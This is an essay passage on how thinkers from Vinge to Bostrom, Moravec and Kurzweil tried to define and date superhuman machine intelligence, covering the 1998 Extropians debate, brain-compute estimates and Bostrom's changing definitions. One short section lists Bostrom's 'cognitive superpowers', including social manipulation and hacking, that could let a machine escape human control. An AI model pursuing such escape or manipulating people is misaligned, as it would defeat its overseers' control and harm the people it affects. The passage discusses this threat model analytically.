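The abilities to predict actions, predict their effects and explain how something works do not imply one another. A homeowner may not know what a plumber will do under the sink but still expect the leak to stop, so an effect can be predictable when the actions are not. A physicist understands how a roulette wheel works but cannot predict the next number. Sailors predicted the tides for centuries before anyone could explain them.

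### The debate of 1998

The economist Robin Hanson wanted a more critical examination of Vinge's idea than it had been getting. He records in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on it. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. Good was invited but did not contribute. The discussion continued from 6 to 20 September 1998 on the email list of the Extropians, a group enthusiastic about overcoming human limits through technology.

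Hal Finney, a cryptographer, challenged a popular analogy in which posthumans are as far above people as people are above insects. The analogy suggests that people will understand nothing about posthumans, just as insects understand nothing about people. Finney objected that insects probably do not understand anything at all, so their failure to understand people is poor evidence about creatures that do understand things.

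For a fairer comparison, Finney considered the built-in model of the world that guides an insect's behaviour. A butterfly finds flowers and avoids large animals, including humans. Its model of humans is right as far as it goes, since some people try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have long prospered alongside people. Finney concluded that humans might likewise predict some simple aspects of posthuman behaviour, even if most posthuman thought remained beyond them.

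Finney chose favourable cases, though. A butterfly's model works on people insofar as they behave like other large animals, but it doesn't help against a pesticide. Species whose models of humans failed badly enough are extinct, so they are missing from the examples. Finney's argument refutes the claim that nothing about posthumans is predictable, but it gives little assurance that people will be able to predict what matters most to them.

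Hanson drew a sharper line between humans and animals. He argued that a goldfish fails to understand people because it cannot think abstractly, not because people are a certain distance above it on a scale of intelligence. Humans can already reason about kinds of mind very different from their own, and a group can understand things that none of its members understands alone. He expected the future to become gradually harder to predict the further ahead one looks, rather than impossible to predict past a particular date.

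Damien Sullivan reached a similar conclusion from the theory of computation, in an essay to which Hanson (1998) referred the list. According to the Church–Turing thesis, one simple kind of machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure, given enough time and memory. A person with pencil and paper can do the work of such a machine. Sullivan inferred that if superhuman thought is computation, humans could in principle follow all of it, although they might run out of time or memory.

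Sullivan's argument shows that there need be no absolute barrier in principle, but a person with an ordinary lifespan may be limited almost as much as if there were one. Someone who worked through one step per second would need about 32 million years to trace a single second of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ steps per second. Carrying out the steps also doesn't guarantee understanding, since a child can do long division by rote without knowing why it works.

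The physicist Michael Nielsen asked what "unpredictable" meant. Most predictions assign higher probabilities to some outcomes than to others, rather than claiming certainty. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, people could predict that Bill Clinton was very likely to win. The laws of physics also rule out some futures, so even a superhuman intelligence probably cannot send a signal faster than light. Vinge had once suggested that after the Singularity any goal would be attainable if humans could state it and objectively measure its success, but he now accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that were unattainable.

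In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of another few years of progress, and that once it existed, progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than before. He thought this mild form was still very credible. His intuition still favoured the strong form, in which humans could not understand superhumans at all, but he admitted he had no "killer argument" against Hanson.

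Hanson had also complained that the word "unknowable" was a "mental block" for many intelligent people, and had asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who used it to cut off analysis. Vinge did not quite rebuke them, but he wrote that he liked to speculate about superhumans himself, and that such speculation would be a matter of life and death if the change came slowly. His 1993 paper had already depended on some foresight. In it he compared humanity to someone who can choose how an avalanche starts, and hoped that people would set good initial conditions. Nick Bostrom pointed out in a comment that people would have no reason to try this if they could know nothing about the outcome.

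After Vinge explained himself, Hanson accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and turned to how fast the change would come. Most thoughtful people would grant that our descendants might be hard to imagine after a billion years of progress. Vinge expected a comparable change within a few years of the first superhuman machines, and Hanson thought Vinge had given no real analysis to support this. Vinge's answers did not satisfy Hanson, who eventually gave up and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that superhumans would bring big changes.

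### The better chess player

Yudkowsky, who took part in the debate, later used chess to separate the claim about actions from the claim about effects. Suppose an amateur plays the world champion. She cannot predict all of the champion's moves, because if she could, she could make the moves the champion would make in her position and play just as well. But she can predict that she will lose. Yudkowsky calls this combination Vingean uncertainty. As an agent becomes more intelligent than the person watching it, the watcher becomes less sure which actions it will take and more sure that they will achieve its goals.

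The amateur can be far more certain of the result than of the moves. Suppose she has an even chance of guessing each of the champion's moves, independently of the rest, and the game lasts forty moves. Her chance of guessing them all is (1/2)⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. She may still be 99.9 percent sure of losing, because a vast number of different games end in her defeat and she does not need to know which one she will play.

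The argument implies only that a stronger player must sometimes find a move that a weaker one would not have found, and even that does not follow in a game as simple as tic-tac-toe. Some of the stronger player's moves are still predictable. Any amateur can foresee, for example, that a champion will recapture after losing a queen.

Predicting the result of a chess game also requires knowing what the players want, which the rules of chess settle, but no such rules settle the goals of a superhuman intelligence. Someone who did not know its goals could be confident that it would achieve them and still have no idea what the world would look like afterwards. In 1998 Bostrom was fairly hopeful that people could make such predictions. He reasoned that people would create the first superintelligences and could influence their values, so anyone who knew those values could predict a good deal about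 the result. He allowed that a serious mistake might give a superintelligence values that nobody had intended, in which case observers would not know its goals or what outcome to expect.

In 2007 Yudkowsky also distinguished Vinge's limit on prediction, which he called the "event horizon", from two other ideas that share the name "singularity". One is accelerating change, in which technology improves along a smooth curve that people can extrapolate. The other is Good's intelligence explosion. Accelerating change can conflict with the event horizon, since using a smooth curve to predict the year of a future invention is the kind of forecast an event horizon would rule out. An intelligence explosion and an event horizon could also occur separately, because people might understand the aims of the machines in an explosion quite well, and the world might take centuries to become one that humans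 could no longer follow.

### Whether unpredictability can be the definition

In his 1998 comment, Bostrom asked what we should say if superintelligence arrived and progress became extremely fast, but the outcome turned out to be predictable. Would there have been no singularity, or would there have been one whose nature Vinge had got wrong? Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the meaning of "singularity". Unpredictability would be an even worse way to define superhuman intelligence, because many unpredictable things are not intelligent.

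| Case | Can an onlooker predict the steps? | Can an onlooker predict the result? | Superhuman? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single spin of a roulette wheel | no | no | no |
| The weather a month ahead | no | only roughly, from the season | no |
| A program that picks legal chess moves at random | no | yes, it loses | no |
| A top chess engine against an amateur | not reliably | yes, it wins | only at chess |

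The most telling comparison is between the chess program that moves at random and the chess engine. If a position has thirty legal moves, an onlooker has a one-in-thirty chance of guessing the random program's move. The onlooker would do better at guessing the engine's moves, because its recaptures and other forced moves are often obvious. If unpredictable actions were the test of intelligence, the random program would be more intelligent than the engine. The engine is the better player because its moves reliably lead to a win, and an onlooker can predict that outcome.

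The future can also be unpredictable without superhuman intelligence. A post to the Extropians list from July 1998 pointed out that people in 1798 could not predict how 1898 would turn out. The post took Vinge's real worry to be that people would be unable even to imagine the possibilities. But a failure of imagination does not require superhuman intelligence either, since hardly anyone in 1798 imagined radio. Hanson (1998) argued the same month that predictions always get harder the further ahead they reach, and that it is a much stronger claim to say the difficulty suddenly increases at a special date.

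The test also fails in the other direction. A machine could far surpass everyone in every domain and still be predictable, if it published its plans a year in advance, in terms an educated reader could follow, and always kept to them. This does not contradict the chess argument, because readers would be relying on the machine's thinking instead of matching it, just as an amateur could predict a champion's moves if told them before each turn. Superhuman intelligence therefore implies at most that people could not foresee all of a machine's actions without help.

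Unpredictability also varies with the person doing the predicting. A chess program's moves may mystify a beginner but not a grandmaster, yet the program cannot be superhuman for only one of them. Michael Lorrey, another member of the list, embraced this dependence on the predictor. He argued that people become more intelligent as technology advances and so see further ahead, which means that the singularity is always in the future. A member who signed as den Otter answered, in a message that J. Maxwell Legg (1998) quoted, that it is more useful to say the singularity begins when superintelligence emerges, which would make it a real event with a fixed date.

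Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman would see the change more as a horizon than as a singularity. He kept the word "singularity" because he expected such a being to differ from a human as much as a human differs from a chimpanzee, or even a goldfish. He compared the change to the growth of a four-cell embryo into a child. The child in some sense includes the embryo, but it would be odd to say the embryo had moved along to better things.

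Vinge himself explains the unpredictability as a consequence of superhuman intelligence. In the 2001 interview he expected the future to be "in some sense unknowable" because the creative impetus would no longer come from humans. This answers Bostrom's question, at least for superhuman intelligence. If machines outdid every human and people still found the resulting world easy to follow, Vinge would have been wrong about a consequence, but the machines would still be more intelligent than humans.

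## Superhuman intelligence measured in computing power, from Moravec to Kurzweil

Neither Good nor Vinge gave a unit for measuring how far ahead of people a machine must be. Computer hardware can be measured in operations per second. If the brain also performs a certain number of operations per second, a faster machine's lead over it can be expressed as a multiple. The roboticist Hans Moravec began trying to estimate the brain's speed in the early 1970s, after he found that his laboratory's computer was far too slow to give a robot even simple stereo vision in real time.

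### Moravec's retina

Moravec first compared the brain with computers by estimating how many switching operations each performed. He recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that his estimate for the brain was about a trillion (10¹²) per second, when AI researchers' computers managed about a million. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, written in 1978, concluded that this millionfold gap could close in ten years. But counting switches is a crude method, because an inefficient circuit may need a thousand switches to produce a result that an efficient one produces with ten switches.

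For his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec compared results instead. He needed a piece of the nervous system whose job programmers already knew how to do, and he chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He sets out the calculation in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, which comes from his later book *Robot*:

1. The retina sends about a million signals down the optic nerve, each reporting an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. It does this about ten times per second, which makes 10⁷ detections per second.
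2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer needs 10⁹ instructions per second to match the retina.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so a computer needs 10⁹ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ instructions per second to match the brain.

The result allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which Moravec admitted is probably too few to simulate a real one. He was thinking of efficient programs that reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons achieves together. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, a paper he submitted in December 1997, he predicted that cheap machines would have enough power in the 2020s.

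In 1988 Moravec used the same figure for the retina but arrived at 10¹³ for the brain, because he scaled by the number of neurons. He later switched to volume on the grounds that neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The older figure is hard to reproduce from his account, since the 1998 chapter lists 10⁸ neurons for the retina and 10¹¹ for the brain, a ratio of 1,000, which would give 10¹² rather than 10¹³.

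The third step is the weakest, and Moravec called it "a risky extrapolation" in *Robots Among Us*. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg objected in 1998 that the retina is flat and highly optimized, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute far more. Moravec replied that the error could go either way. Evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into ordinary brain tissue, because vision is important, or less, because the retina has to be thin enough to see through.

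Moravec found some support for his brain figure in chess. He estimated that Deep Blue applied about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second to the game, roughly a thirtieth of that figure, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could use his brain for chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and if Deep Blue had needed ten times the power to win, an efficiency of one third might have seemed plausible too.

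### Bostrom's upper estimate

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom took Moravec's 10¹⁴ as a lower estimate and worked out an upper one from the brain's wiring. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons. Each has about 5 × 10³ synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals, and each synapse carries about 10² signals per second. Bostrom allowed 5 bits of information per signal:

10¹¹ × (5 × 10³) × 10² × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

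He stated the result as 10¹⁷ operations per second, which means he treated each bit as one operation and rounded down. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together to make one signal stand out from the noise.

The two estimates differ by a factor of at least a thousand, but if computers keep doubling in speed, they cover a thousandfold difference in only ten doublings. Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Reaching a target of T operations per second from there takes log₂(T / (1.5 × 10¹²)) doublings. He considered doubling times of 12 and 18 months.

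| Target (operations per second) | Doublings | Date at 12 months each | Date at 18 months each | Bostrom's dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 6.1 | start of 2004 | start of 2007 | 2004 to 2008 |
| 10¹⁷ | 16.0 | end of 2013 | end of 2021 | 2015 to 2024 |
| 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 17.3 | spring of 2015 | end of 2023 | 2015 to 2024 |

Bostrom's later pair of dates fits the unrounded 2.5 × 10¹⁷, although he wrote 10¹⁷. His date of 2008 is about a year later than the arithmetic gives. Neither discrepancy matters much because, as he pointed out, even if the upper estimate were ten times too low, the date would move by only three to five years.

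The dates are for the best supercomputer in the world, and Bostrom allowed up to ten more years before AI researchers had one as powerful. Moravec's forecasts depended even more on the budget. In 1974 he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could match the brain's computing power in about ten years for a few billion dollars. By 1988 he was forecasting a $10,000 computer with that power by about 2020 or 2030, and in *Robot* a $1,000 one by about 2030. His estimate of the brain's computing power had grown a hundredfold in the meantime.

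### Kurzweil's thresholds

Moravec and Bostrom used operations per second to forecast when machines might match a human. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used multiples of human computing power to mark the stages after that.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil estimated the human brain's computing power at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 10³ connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2020, and as much as all human brains combined by about 2050.

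Press accounts sometimes get the 1999 threshold wrong. Orf (2026), in *Popular Mechanics*, writes that Kurzweil expected human-level AI in 2029, once technology could perform a trillion operations per second. But the supercomputer in Bostrom's calculation had passed a trillion in 1997, so that cannot be the threshold for 2029. Kurzweil predicted human-level intelligence for 2029 because he expected it to take about a decade longer than the hardware.

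In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil used such a multiple to date the singularity to 2045. He now put one brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second and humanity, assuming 10¹⁰ people, at 10²⁶. By the mid-2040s he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second and the world to spend about $10¹² a year on computing. That is enough for a billion purchases of $1,000 each, which would add 10³⁵ calculations per second every year, a billion times the total for all living humans. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, which reprints his 2005 review of the book, Quiggin (2026) identified Moore's law, the regular doubling of what a chip can do, as the key to Kurzweil's argument.

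Kurzweil's "billion" is an explicit margin, unlike Good's "far surpass." Kurzweil also ties the singularity to a later event than Vinge, who places it at the first appearance of greater-than-human intelligence. On Kurzweil's dates, machines reach the human level in 2029 and could be far beyond any individual well before the singularity in 2045.

Comparing a machine with humanity's total also assumes that intelligence adds up across people the way computing operations do. A thousand casual chess players have a thousand times the computing power of one, but they cannot beat a grandmaster by pooling their moves. A machine with the computing power of a billion people might match a billion people, or it might resemble one person who thinks very fast.

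### Computing power and performance

The main objection to all these figures is that computing power is not the same as performance. A supercomputer that forecasts the weather at 10¹⁸ operations per second has ten thousand times the power Moravec estimated for the human brain, but it cannot draft a contract. In the notation p(*s*,*d*), a candidate's score depends on the domain. A count of operations is the same in every domain, so a definition can use it to set the margin by which a machine must exceed humans, but not the scope of domains in which it must do so.

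The count also does not distinguish one person from another. Newton's brain was presumably about as large as anyone else's, so by Moravec's method the best human and the typical human get the same score. Whales score higher than both because their brains are bigger. Bostrom acknowledged that whales and dolphins have much bigger cortices than humans but lack human-level language and abstract understanding. He suggested that the reason might be trivial, perhaps that human brains have a built-in drive to learn about abstract relationships. If so, people are ahead of whales because of that drive, which operations per second do not measure.

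The Foresight Institute's *hepp human equivalent processing power* rates computing power by instructions per second, expressed as a power of ten, and shows that a person's rating depends heavily on the task. A classic Macintosh rates 5.5, while a person doing sums with pencil and paper rates about minus two, or one operation every hundred seconds. The same person's brain, with up to 10¹¹ neurons, 10⁴ connections each and 100 firings per second, would rate up to 17. A person is therefore about thirty million times slower than an old Macintosh at arithmetic, even though the brain's hardware may be hundreds of billions of times more powerful.

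The defenders of the approach mostly accepted that hardware alone does not make a mind. They claimed that computing power limits how soon people can find the software. Vinge wrote in *Technological Singularity* that it was probably foolish to expect human-level intelligence from hardware weaker than a brain. He thought developing the software would involve many false starts, so it would probably arrive only after the hardware had become substantially more powerful than a brain.

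Some history supported Moravec's view. He argued that AI had stalled for decades because researchers' computers stayed at about a million instructions per second, roughly the power of an insect's nervous system. Personal computers then became a hundred times faster by 1997, and programs began to read text and recognize speech while robots drove themselves across the country.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Robin Hanson doubted that computing power sets the pace of AI progress. He pointed out that Moravec's examples came from areas such as chess and image analysis, which many AI researchers had avoided because they thought computing power was the limit there. Other areas might be limited by how much a program knows, and faster machines would not necessarily help with those. Hanson also asked why, if computing power set the pace, it would not make sense to fire most AI researchers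 and buy supercomputers for the rest.

Moravec modeled the suggestion. In his model, 1,000 researchers each have a computer with a millionth of a brain's power, and the power available at a given price doubles every year, so each researcher has a computer as powerful as a brain in year 20. If their employer keeps only ten of them and gives each a machine that costs a hundred times as much, they reach that point in year 14. Moravec still preferred the larger group, because he thought ten people could not get through enough trial and error in the time. Hanson replied that if adding workers never made them less efficient, the best plan would be to stop research at once and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap.

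The exchange weakens Moravec's position, because in his own model the date depends on the number of experiments as well as the hardware. He granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got enormous computers, but maintained that under the conditions of 1998 computing power was "the pacing factor for AI".

### After machines passed the thresholds

The hardware forecasts were good. In an October 2005 postscript, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, above Moravec's figure and within the 2004 to 2008 forecast window. The American supercomputer Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018 and Japan's Fugaku 2.5 × 10¹⁷ in 2020, both within the 2015 to 2024 window.

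Human-level AI did not arrive with the hardware. In 2005 Bostrom saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI, and in 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than half. His predictions about software had been less accurate. In 1998 he guessed that neuroscientists would know enough by about 2012 for programmers to imitate the brain's basic methods, and he doubted that backpropagation, the standard way of training artificial neural networks, would work well beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers now use backpropagation to train the leading models, which have billions of adjustable values.

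Estimates of the brain's computing power have not converged either. Sandberg proposed about 10¹⁶ operations per second in 1998, based on a count of connections between small columns of cortex. Blue Brain, a Swiss project that began in 2005, planned to simulate 10,000 neurons in fine detail on a computer performing 2.28 × 10¹³ operations per second. Bostrom scaled this up to about 2 × 10¹⁹ for a whole brain, but that corresponds to only about nine billion neurons. Using the 10¹¹ neurons from his 1998 calculation would give about 2 × 10²⁰.

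Joseph Carlsmith compared several methods of estimating the computing power needed to match the brain in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough, given the right software, and unlikely that the task would need more than 10²¹. The range is wide partly because some estimates are for simulating every neuron in detail, which takes far more power than running a program that does what the neurons accomplish. Hardware had overtaken the brain by 1997 if the threshold is 10¹² operations per second, Moravec's first estimate, but only in 2018 if it is 10¹⁷.

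In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil lowered his figure to 10¹⁴ operations per second, which he considered the brain's likely maximum, partly because neurons seem to fire about once per second on average rather than 200 times. The same firing rate would reduce Bostrom's 2.5 × 10¹⁷ to 2.5 × 10¹⁵. By Kurzweil's new figure, the best supercomputer already had the power of ten thousand brains, but he kept his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity.

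Kurzweil was still giving both dates in September 2026, but he now describes the singularity as a merger of humans with AI that could multiply human intelligence a millionfold, according to itmania.hu (2026). If everyone's intelligence grew that much, humanity's total would also grow a millionfold. That is a thousandth of the multiple he gave in 2005, so the world could reach the singularity he now describes in 2045 and still fall far short of the earlier one.

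### Training compute in 2026

Developers of current AI models usually count the total operations used in training, not operations per second. According to Our World in Data, the highest estimate in December 2026 was about 9.4 × 10²⁶, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and training computation for notable models had grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010. Dividing such a total by an estimate of the brain's operations per second gives the time a brain would take to perform as many operations.

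| Estimate of the brain | Operations per second | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1997 | 10¹⁴ | 32,000 years | 300,000 years |
| Bostrom's upper estimate, 1998 | 10¹⁷ | 32 years | 300 years |
| Bostrom's figure from Blue Brain, 2005 | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 58 days | 1.5 years |

A training run of 10²⁶ operations can represent hundreds of human lifetimes, part of one life, or a couple of months, depending on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Nobody can tell from the total alone whether a model has done more "thinking" than a person, let alone whether it is more capable.

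Training totals are also a poor guide to which model is stronger. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. The largest may have used more, and a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) guessed that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models did. Still, some frontier models took less than a ninth of the operations estimated for GPT-6 Astra. This is a problem for any definition based on operations, and for bills that use 10²⁶ as a threshold.

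Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested how much more developers can get from a fixed amount of computation. They trained small models on combinations of methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. With 10¹⁹ operations per model, better data raised efficiency 12-fold and better model designs raised it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the same computation was about 44 times as effective in 2025 as in 2019. Each model used only a ten-millionth of 10²⁶ operations, so the factor may differ for the largest models. But any fixed number of operations will correspond to greater ability as methods improve.

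The defenders' claim about timing holds up better. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and the history of hardware suggests why. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 would have needed about two million years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Even with methods a thousand times as efficient, a researcher would have needed two thousand years to test an idea.

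## Bostrom's definitions of 1998 and 2014

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, written in 1997 and published in 1998, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills, scientific creativity and general wisdom. Most of the paper is about hardware, but the definition does not mention computing power. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) defined it as an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". He called this definition tentative.

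Bostrom has also used other wordings. In August 1998 he sent the Extropians an entry, *FAQ* (Bostrom, 1998), for a list of common questions about transhumanism, the movement that hopes to enhance people through technology. It has "greatly outperforms" where the paper has "much smarter than". He gave a third version in *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short essay written when the website Edge asked its contributors what would change everything. The later book of the same title contains two versions, because chapter 3 restates the definition from chapter 2 in different words.

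| Text | Margin | Comparator | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, 1998 | "much smarter" | the best human brains | practically every field, including three named abilities |
| FAQ, 1998 | "greatly outperforms" | the best human brains | practically every field, including the same three abilities |
| Essay, 2009 | "vastly outperforms" | the best human brains | every significant cognitive domain |
| Book, 2014, chapter 2 | "greatly exceeds" | humans | virtually all domains of interest |
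| Book, 2014, chapter 3 | "greatly outperform" | the best current human minds | many very general cognitive domains |

### Being smarter and performing better

Bostrom revised the paper in October 1998, two months after he sent the FAQ, and kept "much smarter", so the FAQ's "outperforms" was not a correction. But the two expressions can classify the same machine differently. Suppose a machine reasons about as well as a good doctor and remembers every medical paper ever published. It would diagnose rare diseases better than any doctor, yet it would be odd to call it much smarter.

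The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has described machines of this kind. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) quotes remarks in which he suggested that growing complexity might one day stall AI research. Computers might then be as smart as humans, with quick access to far more knowledge. He thought this would be very different from superintelligence. He is right under Bostrom's 1998 wording, but under the 2014 wording, which refers to "cognitive performance", such a machine would qualify if its knowledge put it far enough ahead of humans in nearly every domain.

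None of the versions gives a unit for measuring the margin, so "much", "greatly" and "vastly" are as hard to apply as Good's "far". James Fodor's *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, which appeared on a forum in 2018, quotes the definition from the word "exceeds" onwards and so leaves out "greatly". A system slightly better than people at nearly everything would be a superintelligence by Fodor's version but not by Bostrom's.

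### From "the best human brains" to "humans"

The chapter 2 definition compares a superintelligence with "humans", by which Bostrom probably meant the best human minds. In the next paragraph, he defines an "engineering superintelligence" as an intellect that vastly outperforms "the best current human minds" in engineering. In an endnote, he calls his definition "very similar" to Good's, which requires a machine to surpass anyone, however clever. When he restates the definition in chapter 3, he again refers to the best current minds. A reader who sees only the chapter 2 sentence could take "humans" to mean typical humans, which would set a much lower bar.

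The definition in Chapter 3, however, is much less demanding, because it covers "many very general" domains instead of "virtually all". Wilks (2019) quotes this version in a lecture on the dangers of AI and notes that Bostrom admits it is vague. Wilks explains that the definition needs the word "many" because computers have long outperformed people in narrow domains, from arithmetic to chess.

The book's two versions of the definition can classify the same machine differently. Suppose again that there are twenty domains, and that in each one the best human scores 100 and the typical human scores 40. Let "greatly" mean at least twice the score of the human used for comparison.

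| System | Paper, 1998 | Book, chapter 2, if "humans" means typical humans | Book, chapter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 90 in all twenty domains | fails | passes | fails |
| Scores 200 in twelve domains and 30 in the other eight | fails | fails | passes |

The system in the bottom row is far better than the best people in twelve domains and worse than an ordinary person in eight. If "humans" in chapter 2 means the best humans, the system in the top row also fails the chapter 2 definition, but the result for the bottom row doesn't change.

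The word "current" in chapter 3 also fixes the date of the comparison. If people made themselves much cleverer over the next century, a machine would still only have to beat the best minds of the early twenty-first century. The chapter 2 definition has no date, so its standard might rise as people became cleverer.

### The three named abilities

In 1998, Bostrom limited the possible exceptions to "practically every field" by naming scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. The system described earlier, which far surpasses everyone in nineteen domains but does not know what to say to a grieving friend, arguably fails this definition because consoling a friend is a social skill. It passes the 2014 definition, which allows an exception in any domain.

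The two definitions differ more on wisdom. In chapter 3 of the 2014 book, Bostrom describes wisdom as the ability to get the important things approximately right. He imagines an organization of extremely well-coordinated workers who can run most kinds of businesses and invent most kinds of technologies, but who take no proper precautions against catastrophe. After a short burst of growth, everything collapses. Bostrom says that this organization could still be a superintelligence if it were capable enough, whereas under the 1998 definition its lack of wisdom would have counted against it. He warns against putting every desirable quality into one concept of mental functioning.

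Bostrom does not explain why he dropped the list, but the wisdom requirement would have been awkward for the book, much of which concerns extremely capable machines that pursue goals disastrous for people. A critic could have used his earlier wording to argue that machines this unwise were not superintelligent.

Bostrom's approach in his 2009 essay is partway between his definitions of 1998 and 2014. He left the abilities out of the definition of superintelligence but included similar ones in his explanation of "intelligence", which he said covers creativity, social intuition and wisdom as well as "book-smarts".

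### Domains "of interest"

The phrase "of interest" presumably excludes trivial tasks such as tic-tac-toe. But the definition does not specify whose interest matters, which can affect whether a machine qualifies as superintelligent. A machine that is far better than any human at military strategy, codebreaking and logistics but poor at everything else might qualify if the domains are those that interest a general, but not if they are those that interest a head teacher.

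Later in the book, Bostrom compares humans with zebrafish and explains that he is concerned with "humanly relevant complex cognitive tasks". This excludes tasks that matter only to a fish, but a general and a head teacher could still disagree about which human tasks count.

The domains of interest might also be the ones that matter to the book's argument. Bostrom later describes a set of "cognitive superpowers" that could let a machine escape human control. Fodor's *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* lists them as intelligence amplification, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. On this reading, a machine could be a superintelligence even if it couldn't write a decent poem. Social skills would count again, but only as a means of manipulating people.

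### What every version leaves open

All the versions leave open how a superintelligence is built. The paper's examples are a digital computer, a set of networked computers and cultured brain tissue, and the FAQ adds a human brain with extra circuitry. Good's definition covers only machines, so it would exclude the augmented brain and perhaps the cultured tissue.

In both 1998 texts and in the book, Bostrom also leaves open whether a superintelligence is conscious. He explains in the book that he is mainly interested in what would cause a superintelligence to exist and what would happen next. A weapon designed by a machine, for example, has the same effect on its victims whether or not the machine is conscious. Consciousness might still matter greatly to some moral questions, such as whether it would be wrong to switch the machine off.

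In an endnote, Bostrom leaves two further questions open. One is whether a machine's thoughts could be about things, which the philosopher John Searle doubted. Bostrom thinks they could, but considers the question irrelevant to his concerns. The other is whether the "extended mind" thesis is right, that a notebook or a computer can be part of its user's mind. This second question affects the definition more directly than Bostrom suggests. If a mathematician's computer is part of her mind, then "the best current human minds" include computers, and a superintelligence has to outperform her when she is using her software.

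A chess program doesn't meet any version of Bostrom's definition because its abilities are too narrow. His example is Deep Fritz, which he says is smart only at chess. People had once expected chess to be a better sign of general ability. In 1976 Good wrote that a program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace of" machine ultra-intelligence. Three years later Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might prefer to talk about poetry. The programs that eventually won used a fairly simple method to search enormous numbers of moves, and they could do little else.

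Bostrom separates superhuman skill in one domain, which calculators and bats already have, from enough general intelligence "to substitute for humans across the board". *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, quotes the passage for this contrast. A machine with that much general intelligence would be an AGI, but it would also have to greatly outperform humans to be a superintelligence.

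### Machine design as the exception

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on the word "all". Bostrom's "practically every" and "virtually all" allow exceptions, and machine design could be one.

Bostrom's 2014 definition allows for a superintelligence that cannot design better AI systems. Machine design is certainly a domain "of interest", but the definition requires superiority in only "virtually all" such domains. The 1998 paper's definition comes closer to guaranteeing this ability because it requires scientific creativity, which designing a better AI system probably takes. The 2014 definition names no specific abilities.

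In his 2009 essay, Bostrom wrote that superintelligence would be the last invention people need to make because, "by definition", it would be much better at inventing than we are. This follows from the essay's definition, which covers "every significant cognitive domain", as long as inventing is a significant domain. He made nearly the same claim in the FAQ, but the definition there covers "practically every field", which does not support the claim because inventing could be an exception.

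With the 2014 wording, the argument needs the additional premise that any system that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains also exceeds them at designing machines. This is plausible because designing an AI system takes mathematics, programming, planning and the ability to learn from experiments, and it would be strange for a machine to be brilliant at all of these but bad at design. It is still possible, just as many people know music theory thoroughly but cannot write a good tune.

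The premise can be weaker than Good's. Under Bostrom's definition, a domain is an exception if the machine's lead there is less than great, so machine design could be an exception even if the machine is slightly better at it than the best humans. That slight lead may be enough to begin with. Bostrom's own case for a rapid rise in machine intelligence does not rely on the definition. As Brundage summarizes it, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort applied to improving it divided by the difficulty of doing so. No definition can establish whether a machine would add much to that effort.

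### Legg's universal intelligence

Between Bostrom's 1998 paper and his 2014 book, two other authors gave different accounts of whom a superintelligence must surpass and by how much. One was Shane Legg, whose 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, used the universal intelligence measure he had developed with Marcus Hutter. The measure is a weighted sum of an agent's expected rewards in different environments. Each expected reward is between 0 and 1, and an environment's weight halves with every bit in its shortest description. The measure formalizes Legg's idea of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In an endnote to his book, Bostrom invites readers to compare this idea with his own definition.

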